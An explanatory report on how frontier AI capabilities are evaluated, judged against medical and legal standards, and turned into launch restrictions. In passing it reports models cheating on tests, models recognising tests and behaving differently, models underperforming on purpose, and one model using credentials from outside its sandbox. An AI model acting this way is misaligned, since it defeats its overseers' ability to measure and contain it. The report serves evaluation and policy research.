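To find the limit of a model's ability, evaluators need some tasks that it fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which left an interval of 5 to 66 hours around its estimated 12-hour time horizon. AISI's main cyber suite had the same problem by May 2026. Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

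When a model gets the top score on a test, the result can show that the model has passed a threshold, but not that it is below a higher one. Developers who want to clear their strongest models therefore need new tests, which are slow to build. Zero Energy took five months to build, and some models solved it the first time AISI used it.

METR has begun using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's latest results. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A task like this can measure capabilities well beyond those of current models, but people have to grade the answers, which takes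 longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

Leaked questions cause the opposite error, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability. FedScoop reported that Scale held back the data for DualChem, its chemistry benchmark, so that models would not have seen it. But outsiders cannot judge whether hidden questions are any good. Hiding one test's questions also doesn't stop a model from looking up the answers to a public test online while taking it, which AISI found was one of the common methods of cheating.

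### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from ordinary use. The models classified 746 records of conversations and computer work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The study scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

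These figures measure what models can do when asked to look for a test. They don't measure whether models look unprompted or whether doing so affects their behaviour, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one team that found stated awareness of a test had little effect on benchmark behaviour, and another that found it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

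A capability finding is most likely to mislead when the model fails the test. A model cannot fake a working attack, so a success is good evidence once evaluators have ruled out cheating. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are easier to fool, because a model can easily behave well when it knows it is being tested. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model appeared to recognise the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) suggests a less drastic response, an audit that yields a restricted claim instead of a capability score.

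### What outside evaluators need

Several of these errors are easier to find with more access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Ask questions, read the model's reasoning, use versions without refusal training or filters | Also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its outputs | Also inspect and alter its internal workings |
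| Information | Instructions and tools given to the model, topics in its training data, summary of the developer's own tests | Also the detailed methods of those tests | Also full test reports and the contents of training datasets |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

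Training the model further helps evaluators elicit its capabilities. Knowing the model's instructions helps them tell whether it can't do a task or is following a rule against it. Evaluators also need time to fix failed runs and build tests for the specific model. Deeper access can't make up for a lack of time, because evaluators need time to use it. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and another outside evaluator had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

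These restrictions depend on test results, so they seem to call for AL3 access. As of January 2026, however, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 on a closed model. Developers fear leaks of trade secrets, and an evaluator could misuse an unprotected model. Charnock and colleagues argue that AL2 is already feasible if evaluators work through a controlled connection that leaves the model on the developer's servers. METR's access to Sol was closer to AL1. OpenAI gave METR a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for the harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

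### From scores to a judgement

Scores alone are rarely enough to establish a finding. METR did not consider any of its three time horizons for Sol a robust measurement, but still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, neither of which suggested that Sol was far ahead of its rivals. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but the conclusion depended on the developer's data and on progress continuing smoothly.

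Expert judgement needs checking as much as scores do. Before the biology trial's results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, and 12% of those without. Both predictions were too high, and the predicted advantage did not appear. In cyber, progress was faster than AISI expected. Experts overestimated models in one field and underestimated them in another, so no simple correction would fix their judgements.

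A better precaution is to ask each expert to write down an estimate before seeing the scores or hearing colleagues' views. The evaluators can then see how much the test changed anyone's mind. An expert who wants to override a score should identify the fault in the test and explain whether it raised or lowered the result. For example, there is reason to lower an estimate if a router made the network easier to enter, or to raise it if the computing budget was small.

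### Writing a finding that others can repeat

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, has a good short conclusion. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to two threats, automated AI research and a model that spreads copies of itself. It gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and explained that nothing important to the risk had changed in the model's design, training incentives or ability to act. A reader can see which dangers the conclusion covers and which facts would undermine it.

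To repeat the work, a later reviewer also needs the exact version of the model, its harness and budget, the scoring rule, every known fault in the test and access to the logs. The invented company's finding might read:

> Version 3.2 of the model has reached the threshold. We tested it from 2 to 27 March, with refusal training removed and filters off. Team A recorded 6 working attacks on 40 programs and Team B recorded 5. Both teams used the tools listed in Annex 1 and spent at most $5,000 on computing per program. In two further runs, the model got in through a fault in our test network. We counted these as failures, but counting them as successes would not change the finding. We did not test the model against human defenders or measure how much it helps a skilled attacker. One of our five reviewers disagreed with the finding because three of Team A's attacks used closely related flaws.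 Annex 2, which is open only to approved reviewers, contains the logs and the attacks. We will keep this version available for retesting until the restriction ends.

Repeating the whole test could cost up to $400,000 in computing, but a reviewer could replay the 11 recorded attacks for much less. If two of Team A's attacks and one of Team B's failed in the replay, neither team would have the five successes that the trigger requires, and the company would have to replace the full restriction with the provisional one.

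## Whether a finding can support a decision as a diagnosis does

Replaying the recorded attacks would show whether the company's finding is repeatable, but not whether it justifies limiting the model. Doctors have long made this kind of judgment, because a test result can lead to an operation, a drug with side effects or confinement in a locked ward. By medical standards, some capability findings are strong. A working attack on real software is better evidence than the single interview behind many psychiatric diagnoses. Findings that a model lacks an ability are much weaker. Even when a diagnosis is certain, doctors still have to decide what to do with the patient, and a finding about a model likewise leaves open what to do about the model.

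### What makes a diagnosis fit to act on

A doctor can act on a diagnosis most confidently when five conditions hold. First, there is a *reference standard*, a more reliable method of checking the diagnosis, such as a pathologist's examination of tissue from a suspected cancer. Second, different examiners reach the same diagnosis in the same patient. Third, researchers have measured how often the test is wrong. Fourth, the condition has a known course, so the doctor can predict what will happen without treatment. Fifth, a treatment works for people with this diagnosis.

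Capability findings come closest to having a reference standard in cybersecurity. The outside evaluator Irregular reproduced the database flaw that GPT-6 Astra had found, which left little room to dispute the finding. Biology has no equivalent, because the decisive experiment would be to build the weapon. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues had to use a common laboratory virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

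No field has a reference standard for the absence of an ability. If a model fails to break into any program, only a later success with better methods can prove the result wrong. Doctors have the same problem with slow-developing diseases, so they follow up patients they have cleared to see how many fall ill. A developer could similarly retest its cleared models whenever its elicitation methods improve.

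Unlike a disease, a model with fixed parameters does not change on its own. But users acquire better tools, larger computing budgets and new ways to train the model further, so they can usually get it to do more a year after the test. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore goes out of date sooner than a finding that it is above one.

Developers can respond to a finding with filters, identity checks or closed access, as doctors respond to a diagnosis with treatment, but they have trouble showing how much harm these restrictions prevent. A hospital can compare treated patients with untreated ones, whereas a developer launches each model once, so nobody sees what would have happened under a different restriction.

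### How well examiners agree

Clinicians often disagree as well. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, went through a large test of agreement before its fifth edition. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes how two clinicians at each of 11 academic centres separately interviewed the same patients, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called *kappa*:

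$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of patients on whom the two clinicians agree, and $P_e$ is the share on whom they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the pooled kappa was 0.67, which the researchers class as very good. For major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, it was 0.28, which they class as questionable. The results from the Houston site, and the number of patients there with each disorder, imply that clinicians agreed on about 85% of patients for PTSD and 65% for depression. Chance alone would have produced 51% and 54% agreement.

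Agreement also varied between hospitals. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio. Overall, 14 of the 23 diagnoses with precise enough results had good or very good agreement, and three had unacceptable agreement.

These were first interviews with little outside information. An accompanying editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, gave a fairly hopeful estimate that two-thirds of patients in a general psychiatric practice would receive a reliable main diagnosis at their first visit. The rest might need more than one interview.

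Critics who reject capability findings as less reliable than diagnoses are therefore comparing them with idealized diagnoses. But doctors can accept weak agreement on depression (a kappa of 0.28) partly because the first treatment is usually mild, the patient can refuse it, and both can reconsider at the next appointment. Weak agreement is a much poorer basis for detaining someone, and it is also a poorer basis for a closed launch than for a filter on a few kinds of request.

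To calculate a kappa for capability evaluations, two teams would have to test the same set of models independently and give a verdict on each. The invented company's teams agreed about one model, which is reassuring, but one model is too few to measure agreement. They also used the same tools and the same list of programs, so they could easily share a mistake. The field trials paper illustrates this danger with fever, since clinicians can reliably agree on who has one without having identified a disease.

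Evaluators will agree less if they choose their own methods. Even within METR, the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on the rule for scoring cheating. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluators may also have less information than the developer. If they then disagree with the developer, the missing information may be the reason, just as a second doctor may disagree with the first because they haven't seen the X-ray.

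### Whether the test measures the ability it names

A test has *construct validity* if its scores reflect the *construct* it is meant to measure, such as depression or skill at attacking networks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), construct validity became a problem for language models when researchers stopped looking only at accuracy on particular tasks and began to treat scores as evidence of general capabilities. Someone who only wants translations can take a translation score at face value, but concluding from it that the model understands language requires a further argument.

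*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a grading scheme for such arguments, in which even the top grade warrants only moderate confidence. To earn that grade, a study must define the ability precisely and test its core, not just behaviour that resembles it. The results should match other measures of the same ability, if any exist. The study must also distinguish the ability from neighbouring ones and address other explanations, such as memorisation.

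The invented company's test has a weakness by these criteria. Its trigger counts an attack if the program's makers did not know of the flaw. But somebody else may have described that flaw on an obscure forum, and the description may have been in the model's training data. The attack would then show that the model can exploit a flaw, but not that it can find one. The company should search for earlier descriptions of all 11 flaws before relying on its finding.

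*The Evaluation Differential* separates construct validity from two other concerns. *Ecological validity* is how closely the test resembles real use, so it matters that AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. *Inference validity* concerns which claims the results can support. Developers' *system cards*, which describe a model's tests and safety, usually put test results next to conclusions about safety without stating the reasoning that connects them. Breaking into 6 of 40 programs supports the claim that a model can exploit unknown flaws in some widely used software, but not the claim that it could shut down a power station.

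Extending a finding even to similar tasks is risky. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks. But on one complex task, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it.

Faulty questions and irrelevant wording can also change a score even when the model's ability stays the same. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends defining in advance what a test should measure, using more than one kind of test and inspecting individual failures. Critics of restrictions can fairly cite these faults to challenge a high score. But faulty questions can also make a capable model fail, so poor validity is not a reason to release a model with a low score.

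### What a result is worth

Suppose that a test measures the right thing but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Four quantities describe how far to trust it:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of models with the ability that the test flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of models without the ability that the test clears.
- The *base rate* is the probability, before testing, that a model of this kind has the ability.
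- The *predictive value* of a result is the probability that it is right. For a positive result, this is the share of flagged models that have the ability. For a negative result, it is the share of cleared models that lack it.

People often confuse sensitivity with predictive value. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that a test for it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

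| Invented example | Has the ability | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Negative result | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The test flags 40 of the 50 models that have the dangerous ability. It also flags 95 models that lack it, because there are 950 of those. A flagged model therefore has only a 40 in 135 chance (29.6%) of having the ability, compared with 10 in 865 (1.2%) for a cleared model.

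The general formulas come from Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $\mathrm{Se}$ the sensitivity and $\mathrm{Sp}$ the specificity, then

$$P(\text{ability}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{\mathrm{Se}\,\pi}{\mathrm{Se}\,\pi + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\pi)}$$

$$P(\text{ability}\mid\text{negative}) = \frac{(1-\mathrm{Se})\,\pi}{(1-\mathrm{Se})\,\pi + \mathrm{Sp}\,(1-\pi)}$$

A second positive result from an equally good test would raise the probability from 29.6% to 77% if the two tests' errors were independent. It would raise it much less if both tests used the same faulty network or the same weak prompts.

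In this example, a negative result is more reassuring than a positive one is alarming, but that can easily change. If the base rate is 20% and the sensitivity only 40%, the test misses 120 of the 200 dangerous models and clears 720 of the 800 others. A model that tests negative then has a 14.3% chance of having the ability, nearly three times the base rate in the original example.

Both changes are realistic. The base rate rises as each generation of models becomes more capable. Sensitivity may be falling. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because more models recognise when they are being tested. Konrad and colleagues also cite research in which language models selectively underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities when prompted or trained to do so.

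### How high the probability must be

Is a 29.6% chance enough to restrict a model? The formula for acting on doubt in the discussion of triggers has an older medical counterpart. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to a 1975 paper by two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer. Let $C$ be the cost of treating a healthy person and $B$ the net benefit of treating a sick one. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

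$$\frac{C}{C+B}.$$

For a model, $C$ is the loss from a needless restriction. $B$ is the harm that restricting a dangerous model would prevent, minus the loss to honest users. The earlier formula used the total loss from releasing a dangerous model where this one uses $B$. If attackers can switch to a rival's model, the restriction prevents little and $B$ is small, even if the attacks would be severe.

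If $B$ is 20 times $C$, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. A model with a 29.6% chance of having the ability is far above it. Of every 135 restrictions on such models, 95 would be needless and cause losses of $95C$ in total, while the other 40 would prevent losses of $800C$. Restriction remains worthwhile as long as $B$ is at least 2.4 times $C$.

In the first example, a negative result leaves a 1.2% chance, so the developer can release the model. In the second, it leaves a 14.3% chance, and the developer should restrict the model even though it passed.

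Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, extended this reasoning to the decision whether to test at all. They derived two further thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would leave the disease too unlikely. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave it too likely. If the test itself costs nothing, the thresholds are

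$$\frac{(1-\mathrm{Sp})\,C}{(1-\mathrm{Sp})\,C+\mathrm{Se}\,B} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\mathrm{Sp}\,C}{\mathrm{Sp}\,C+(1-\mathrm{Se})\,B}.$$

With the better of the two invented tests and $B = 20C$, the thresholds are 0.6% and 18.4%. If a developer already thinks there is a 25% chance that its model has the ability, no result from this test could justify release, so it needs a more sensitive test. With the weaker test, the upper threshold is only 7%. Delay and expense narrow the range in which testing is worthwhile. The models that look most dangerous therefore need the best tests, and a quick check is useful mainly for models that are probably harmless.

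The choice of $B$ and $C$ depends on values as well as evidence. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of patients who have had a blood clot and must decide whether to keep taking a drug that prevents clots but can cause serious bleeding. For a patient who considers a clot and a serious bleed equally bad, the drug is worthwhile if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%. For one who considers a clot 22 times worse, the threshold is 0.3%. Similarly, a developer and a hospital could accept the same finding but disagree about the restriction, and further testing wouldn't settle it.

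### Why the rates are hard to measure

The error rates in these examples are invented because an evaluator would find it very hard to supply real ones. To measure sensitivity, researchers need models that they know have the ability. Estimating a sensitivity of around 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 such models, but for the most serious abilities there may be only a handful. Many of these are versions of one another, so they don't provide independent evidence.

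Estimates of a test's sensitivity can also be circular. Researchers usually know that a model has an ability because it passed a test. If they measure the test's sensitivity on the models that passed it, it will look nearly perfect. Even a different test will look more sensitive than it is, because the models that clearly have the ability are the easiest to detect. Models near the threshold are harder to detect, and nobody knows which of them have the ability.

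Specificity is easier to study because there are many old and weak models to test. But a test that clears a small model from 2022 may still flag a capable, harmless model from 2026. The base rate has no obvious source. A doctor can look up how common a disease is among patients of a certain age, but a new frontier model is more capable than most models in any group it might be compared with.

Researchers could learn more about sensitivity by planting cases. One team would train several models to have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability and to hide it. A second team would test these models along with ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. The share of planted models it caught would give an estimate of sensitivity when a model deliberately hides an ability, but not when testing fails for other reasons, such as poor tools.

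In the meantime, a decision-maker can check whether the uncertainty would change the decision. Suppose two experts accept the better invented test, but one puts the base rate at 5% and the other at 20%. After a positive result, they would estimate the probability of the ability at 29.6% and 66.7%. Both figures are well above the 4.8% threshold, so the experts can agree to restrict the model. After a negative result, their estimates would be 1.2% and 5.3%, on either side of the threshold. The decision would then depend on the base rate, and the developer would need either a better test or a reason to prefer one expert's estimate.

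### What a diagnosis cannot decide

Under European human rights law, a diagnosis is only one of the conditions for detaining a patient. The leading case concerned Frits Winterwerp, a Dutchman. His local mayor had him committed to a psychiatric hospital in 1968, after Winterwerp stole documents from a registry office and the police found him lying naked in a cell. According to the Council of Europe's *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands*, local courts renewed his detention each year through the 1970s, while he insisted that he was neither ill nor dangerous.

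In 1979 the European Court of Human Rights held that, except in an emergency, a state may detain someone as being of "unsound mind" only under three conditions:

1. Objective medical expertise has reliably shown that the person has a true mental disorder.
2. The disorder is of a kind or degree that warrants compulsory confinement.
3. The disorder persists for as long as the confinement continues.

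The Court accepted that Winterwerp's detention met all three conditions. It had some hesitation about the first six weeks, when he was held under an emergency procedure, but did not find that detention unlawful.

A rule for models could have the same structure. Competent evaluators would have to establish the ability by objective methods. The ability would have to be serious enough to warrant the particular restriction, so a finding might justify a filter but not a closed launch. The restriction would lose its basis if the finding stopped being true. The emergency exception corresponds to a provisional limit imposed because a developer cannot yet rule the ability out.

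Courts don't always insist on a precise diagnosis. *Constancia v The Netherlands (Dec) Summary* describes a 2015 decision about a man who had refused every examination of his mental state, so doctors could not say exactly what disorder he had. The Court still accepted his confinement, because earlier reports, the criminal file and recordings of his interrogations supported the conclusion that he was severely disturbed. If a developer refuses to let evaluators test a model, a regulator could likewise rely on indirect evidence, such as records of the model's use. A regulator that had never asked for access could not justify this in the same way, because the man's own refusal had caused the gap in the evidence.

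American law also requires more than a diagnosis before a state may commit someone as a danger to others. Levy and Cohen (2016), in *Commentary on Szmukler*, explain that mental illness must cause the danger. Most of the more than 300 disorders in the DSM would not meet the legal definition of mental illness. Ohio's definition, for example, requires a substantial disorder that "grossly impairs" judgment, behaviour or the ability to cope with ordinary life.

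Predicting danger is harder than diagnosing a disorder. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined studies of 24,847 people in 13 countries whom clinicians or researchers had assessed with standard risk tools. The tools for predicting violence flagged 92% of those who went on to commit a violent offence, but their specificity was only 36%, meaning they also flagged 64% of those who did not. A median of 41% of people rated moderate or high risk later offended violently, while 91% of those rated low risk did not.

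With the median base rate of 32%, the formulas above give 40% and 91%, close to these results. If 5% of the people had been violent, the same tools would have been right about 7% of those they flagged. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools are good at identifying low-risk people, but that the evidence does not support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release. A capability trigger designed to miss almost nothing could have the same pattern of errors, and would then be most useful for deciding which models need no further attention.

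More recent research on these tools is not much more encouraging. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. They pooled results for the four tools with enough good data on violent reoffending. The AUROC, which measures how well a tool ranks reoffenders above other patients, was between 0.64 and 0.72 for these tools, where guessing would give 0.5. The reviewers judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, and only nine studies reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values.

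Psychiatrists, too, have used tests to inform decisions about people's liberty without knowing the tests' error rates well. This is a reason not to dismiss AI evaluations merely because their error rates are unknown, but it doesn't show that the practice is a good one. Ogonah and colleagues advise services not to use these tests in deciding how long patients stay unless studies have shown that the tests have high sensitivity.

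### From ability to harm

A model with a dangerous ability does harm only if someone tries to misuse it, the safeguards fail to stop them, and the intended victims fail to defend themselves. These conditions can matter more to the decision than the test result does.

In another invented example, a model with the ability would lead to 21 successful attacks a year if the company released it without protections. A closed launch would prevent them all, but its harm to honest users would equal that of one attack, whether or not the model is dangerous. The net benefit $B$ of restricting a dangerous model is then 20 and the cost $C$ of a needless restriction is 1, which gives the threshold of 4.8% again. Now suppose the company can release the model with a filter that stops 90% of the attacks. A closed launch would prevent only the remaining 2.1, so $B$ falls to 1.1 and the threshold rises to 48%.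 The same finding, a 29.6% chance that the model has the ability, no longer justifies a closed launch.

The calculation depends on keeping ability and harm separate. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the threshold for treatment can be wrong when the definition of a disease already includes the outcome that the treatment should prevent. In the trial behind the blood clot example, 7.1% of patients without the drug had another clot. If a doctor defines the disease as having another clot, and also uses the 7.1% risk to calculate the benefit of treatment, the doctor counts the same risk twice and would treat only when the probability of disease exceeds 83%. The correct calculation treats the patient's tendency to form clots as certain and gives a threshold of 5.9%.

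A risk-based trigger can lead an official to discount for the same factor twice. Google DeepMind's first level for weapons of mass destruction refers to the expected harm that a model adds, which already reflects how likely people are to misuse it. If an official estimates the probability that a model has reached this level, and then discounts the possible harm because few people would attempt an attack, the second discount will make the restriction look less justified than it is. With a trigger based on capability alone, the official can estimate the model's capability first and consider attackers and safeguards afterwards.

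Konrad and colleagues take the separation further, arguing that evidence of what a system can do is never enough to authorise its use, and that institutions should authorise particular uses instead of whole models. A hospital can let a surgeon operate without a theory of her mind, but it needs evidence of her competence, a defined role, records of her results and a way to withdraw her permission. They would require comparable protections for AI, with a named party responsible for each use and a way for the people affected to appeal, and would not let a strong test result make up for a missing protection.

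This proposal was written for AI in fields such as health care, credit, employment and criminal justice, where an organisation openly uses a system for a stated purpose. It suits a release to vetted security firms, which can agree to a defined use and to monitoring. It is less helpful for a public launch, because criminals will not declare their intended use. The developer must then judge the whole range of likely uses, and the model's underlying ability becomes much more important.

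### Where a model differs from a patient

Detaining a patient takes away a person's liberty, and the law demands strong justification for that. Restricting a model's launch detains nobody, but it affects the interests of the developer, its customers and the people whom an attacker might harm. A decision-maker can therefore restrict a launch on a lower probability than a court would need to detain someone, as long as $C$ includes everything that honest users lose.

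Evaluators also have opportunities that doctors lack. In the DSM-5 field trials, each patient had two interviews. A developer can make a thousand copies of a model, give each team the same version and run every task hundreds of times. It can also train away the model's refusals, whereas a doctor cannot make a patient cooperate. Repetition reduces random error, so there is little excuse for a finding that depends on a few lucky runs when the developer can afford the computing for more. But repetition does not correct a mistake in the test itself, such as a misconfigured router that makes the test network easier to break into on every run.

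A finding may apply to only one version of a model, because developers can alter the model. A patient's diagnosis may also change, but the doctor knows it is the same patient. A model's developer has to show that any later version is similar enough for the finding to still apply.

Copying also makes a mistake more dangerous. If a developer wrongly clears an open-weight model, the danger may come from anyone who downloads it, whereas if a doctor wrongly clears a patient, it comes from only one person.

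The law treats infection differently. Levy and Cohen point out that American authorities may quarantine someone they reasonably suspect of carrying a dangerous communicable disease, without having to show mental illness or intent to harm. They give three reasons for the difference. An epidemic can kill far more people than a murderer can, a carrier left free is much more likely to cause harm than a person who makes threats, and quarantine is sometimes the only way to stop a disease, while there are other ways to restrain a would-be killer.

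An open-weight model with a serious biological capability could meet all three conditions. The possible death toll is very large, one of its millions of users may well attempt an attack, and an attacker can remove any filter from a copy on their own computer. If the model stays on the developer's servers, however, the developer can filter requests, monitor accounts and withdraw access. The same finding might therefore justify keeping a model's parameters private while still letting the public use it under supervision.

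## Choosing the restriction

A developer that finds its model can attack well-defended software can respond in many ways, from watching accounts more closely to taking the model off the market. It should choose whatever prevents most of the feared harm while burdening everyone else as little as possible, which often means combining several measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted new models in 2026, in different ways.

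### From monitoring to withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups the ways of restricting a released model into limits on who can use it, how often, with which features and for what purposes, plus complete shutdown. The table below divides these further and adds the option of not launching the model.

| Measure | Threat it answers | Cost to legitimate users | Can the developer reverse it? |
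|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Misuse spread over many requests; a model that exceeds its instructions | Less privacy, some interruptions | Yes, but it has already seen the data |
| Request filter | Specific kinds of harmful help | False alarms, mostly in the filtered field | Yes, and it can adjust the filter at any time |
| Feature limit, such as no running of code | Attacks that need the feature | Honest users lose the feature too | Yes |
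| Rate limit | Attacks on a large scale | Heavy users must wait or do less | Yes |
| Identity check | Anonymous attackers, and banned users who return | Effort and privacy; some people lack documents | Yes, if it also deletes the records |
| Trusted-partner access | Misuse by anyone outside a vetted group | Everyone else goes without, including many defenders | Yes, and it can widen the group in steps |
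| Withholding | All misuse by outsiders | Nobody outside the company benefits | Yes, but users don't recover the lost time |
| Withdrawal | Misuse of a model already on sale | Products built on the model stop working | Yes, but not the disruption or any earlier attacks |

The order is only approximate. For an accountant, a filter that blocks nearly every question about biology is much milder than a closed launch, but a biologist would hardly notice the difference.

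Monitoring can catch attackers who split a task into harmless-looking requests, but only if the developer keeps records. Anthropic requires all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a system the company designed later, which leaves the data in the customer's own storage and runs automated checks there.

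Rate limits work best when the harm depends on volume. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit. Attackers then use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later. It can exempt those customers only because it had drawn up a list of them beforehand. A rate limit would do little against someone who needs a single pathogen design. For that threat, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model's outputs.

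Withdrawing a model is hardest on customers who depend on it, as Anthropic's customers found when a government order led the company to disable two models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers use their contracts to reserve the right to restrict access, and that they arrange substitute systems in advance.

### A test of fit

A decision-maker can check a proposed measure by asking four questions in order:

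1. Does it address the capability that evaluators found?
2. Would a milder measure do?
3. Does it shut out defenders along with attackers?
4. Can the developer enforce it?

Restrictions often fail to address the risk that prompted them because "cyber risk" covers two threats. OpenAI distinguishes malicious users from a model that takes unauthorised actions by itself. Vetting customers does little about the second threat, since a model can exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that they were supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The appropriate response to a result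 like Mythos 5's is further training, tighter permissions or monitoring of the model's actions, whoever the customer is.

Whether a milder measure would do is partly a matter of arithmetic. In the previous section's invented example, a model with the dangerous ability would lead to 21 successful attacks a year if the company released it unprotected. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the ability, $a$ the share of attacks that still succeed under a measure, and $h$ the measure's cost to honest users, counted in attacks. The expected cost of the measure is then

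$$21pa + h.$$

| Invented example | $a$ | $h$ | Expected cost if $p$ = 30% | Expected cost if $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100% | 0 | 6.30 | 18.90 |
| Filter | 10% | 0.2 | 0.83 | 2.09 |
| Filter and identity checks | 4% | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1.16 |
| Closed launch | 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 30%, the best choice is the filter with identity checks. The closed launch becomes better only when $p$ exceeds 71%. Without identity checks, the closed launch would be better than the filter when $p$ is 38% or higher. So a developer with good intermediate safeguards will have to close a launch less often, but it needs to test those safeguards to estimate $a$.

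A closed launch also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). But one partner can protect many people who have no access to the model. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, described how successive Claude models had helped to harden the Firefox browser, with fewer and subtler flaws left after each round. A small group of partners is therefore more useful when the worst flaws are in a few widely used programs than when they are scattered through thousands of obscure ones.

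Developers can help the owners of those obscure programs without giving them the model. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Mythos 5 would run behind a security product. Customers submit their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a person must approve. They cannot ask the model to write an attack. The invented company could offer the same service to the hospital's software supplier, which was not among its 50 vetted firms. It would have to check who owned the code, since an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's program.

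A restriction also has to withstand people who try to get round it. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's protections), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a 16% chance if the company closed the account after two. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra has protections besides refusal. Still, refusals are much more useful when someone is watching the account and the attacker can't simply open another after it is closed.

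### One model as two products

In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (training another model on Claude's answers). Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, without the cyber filters. When a filter detects a request in a restricted area, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

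This fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, which matters because nearly all alarms are probably false. Anthropic reported that the filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the figure were 5%, and one session in 10,000 were a real attack, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be harmless.

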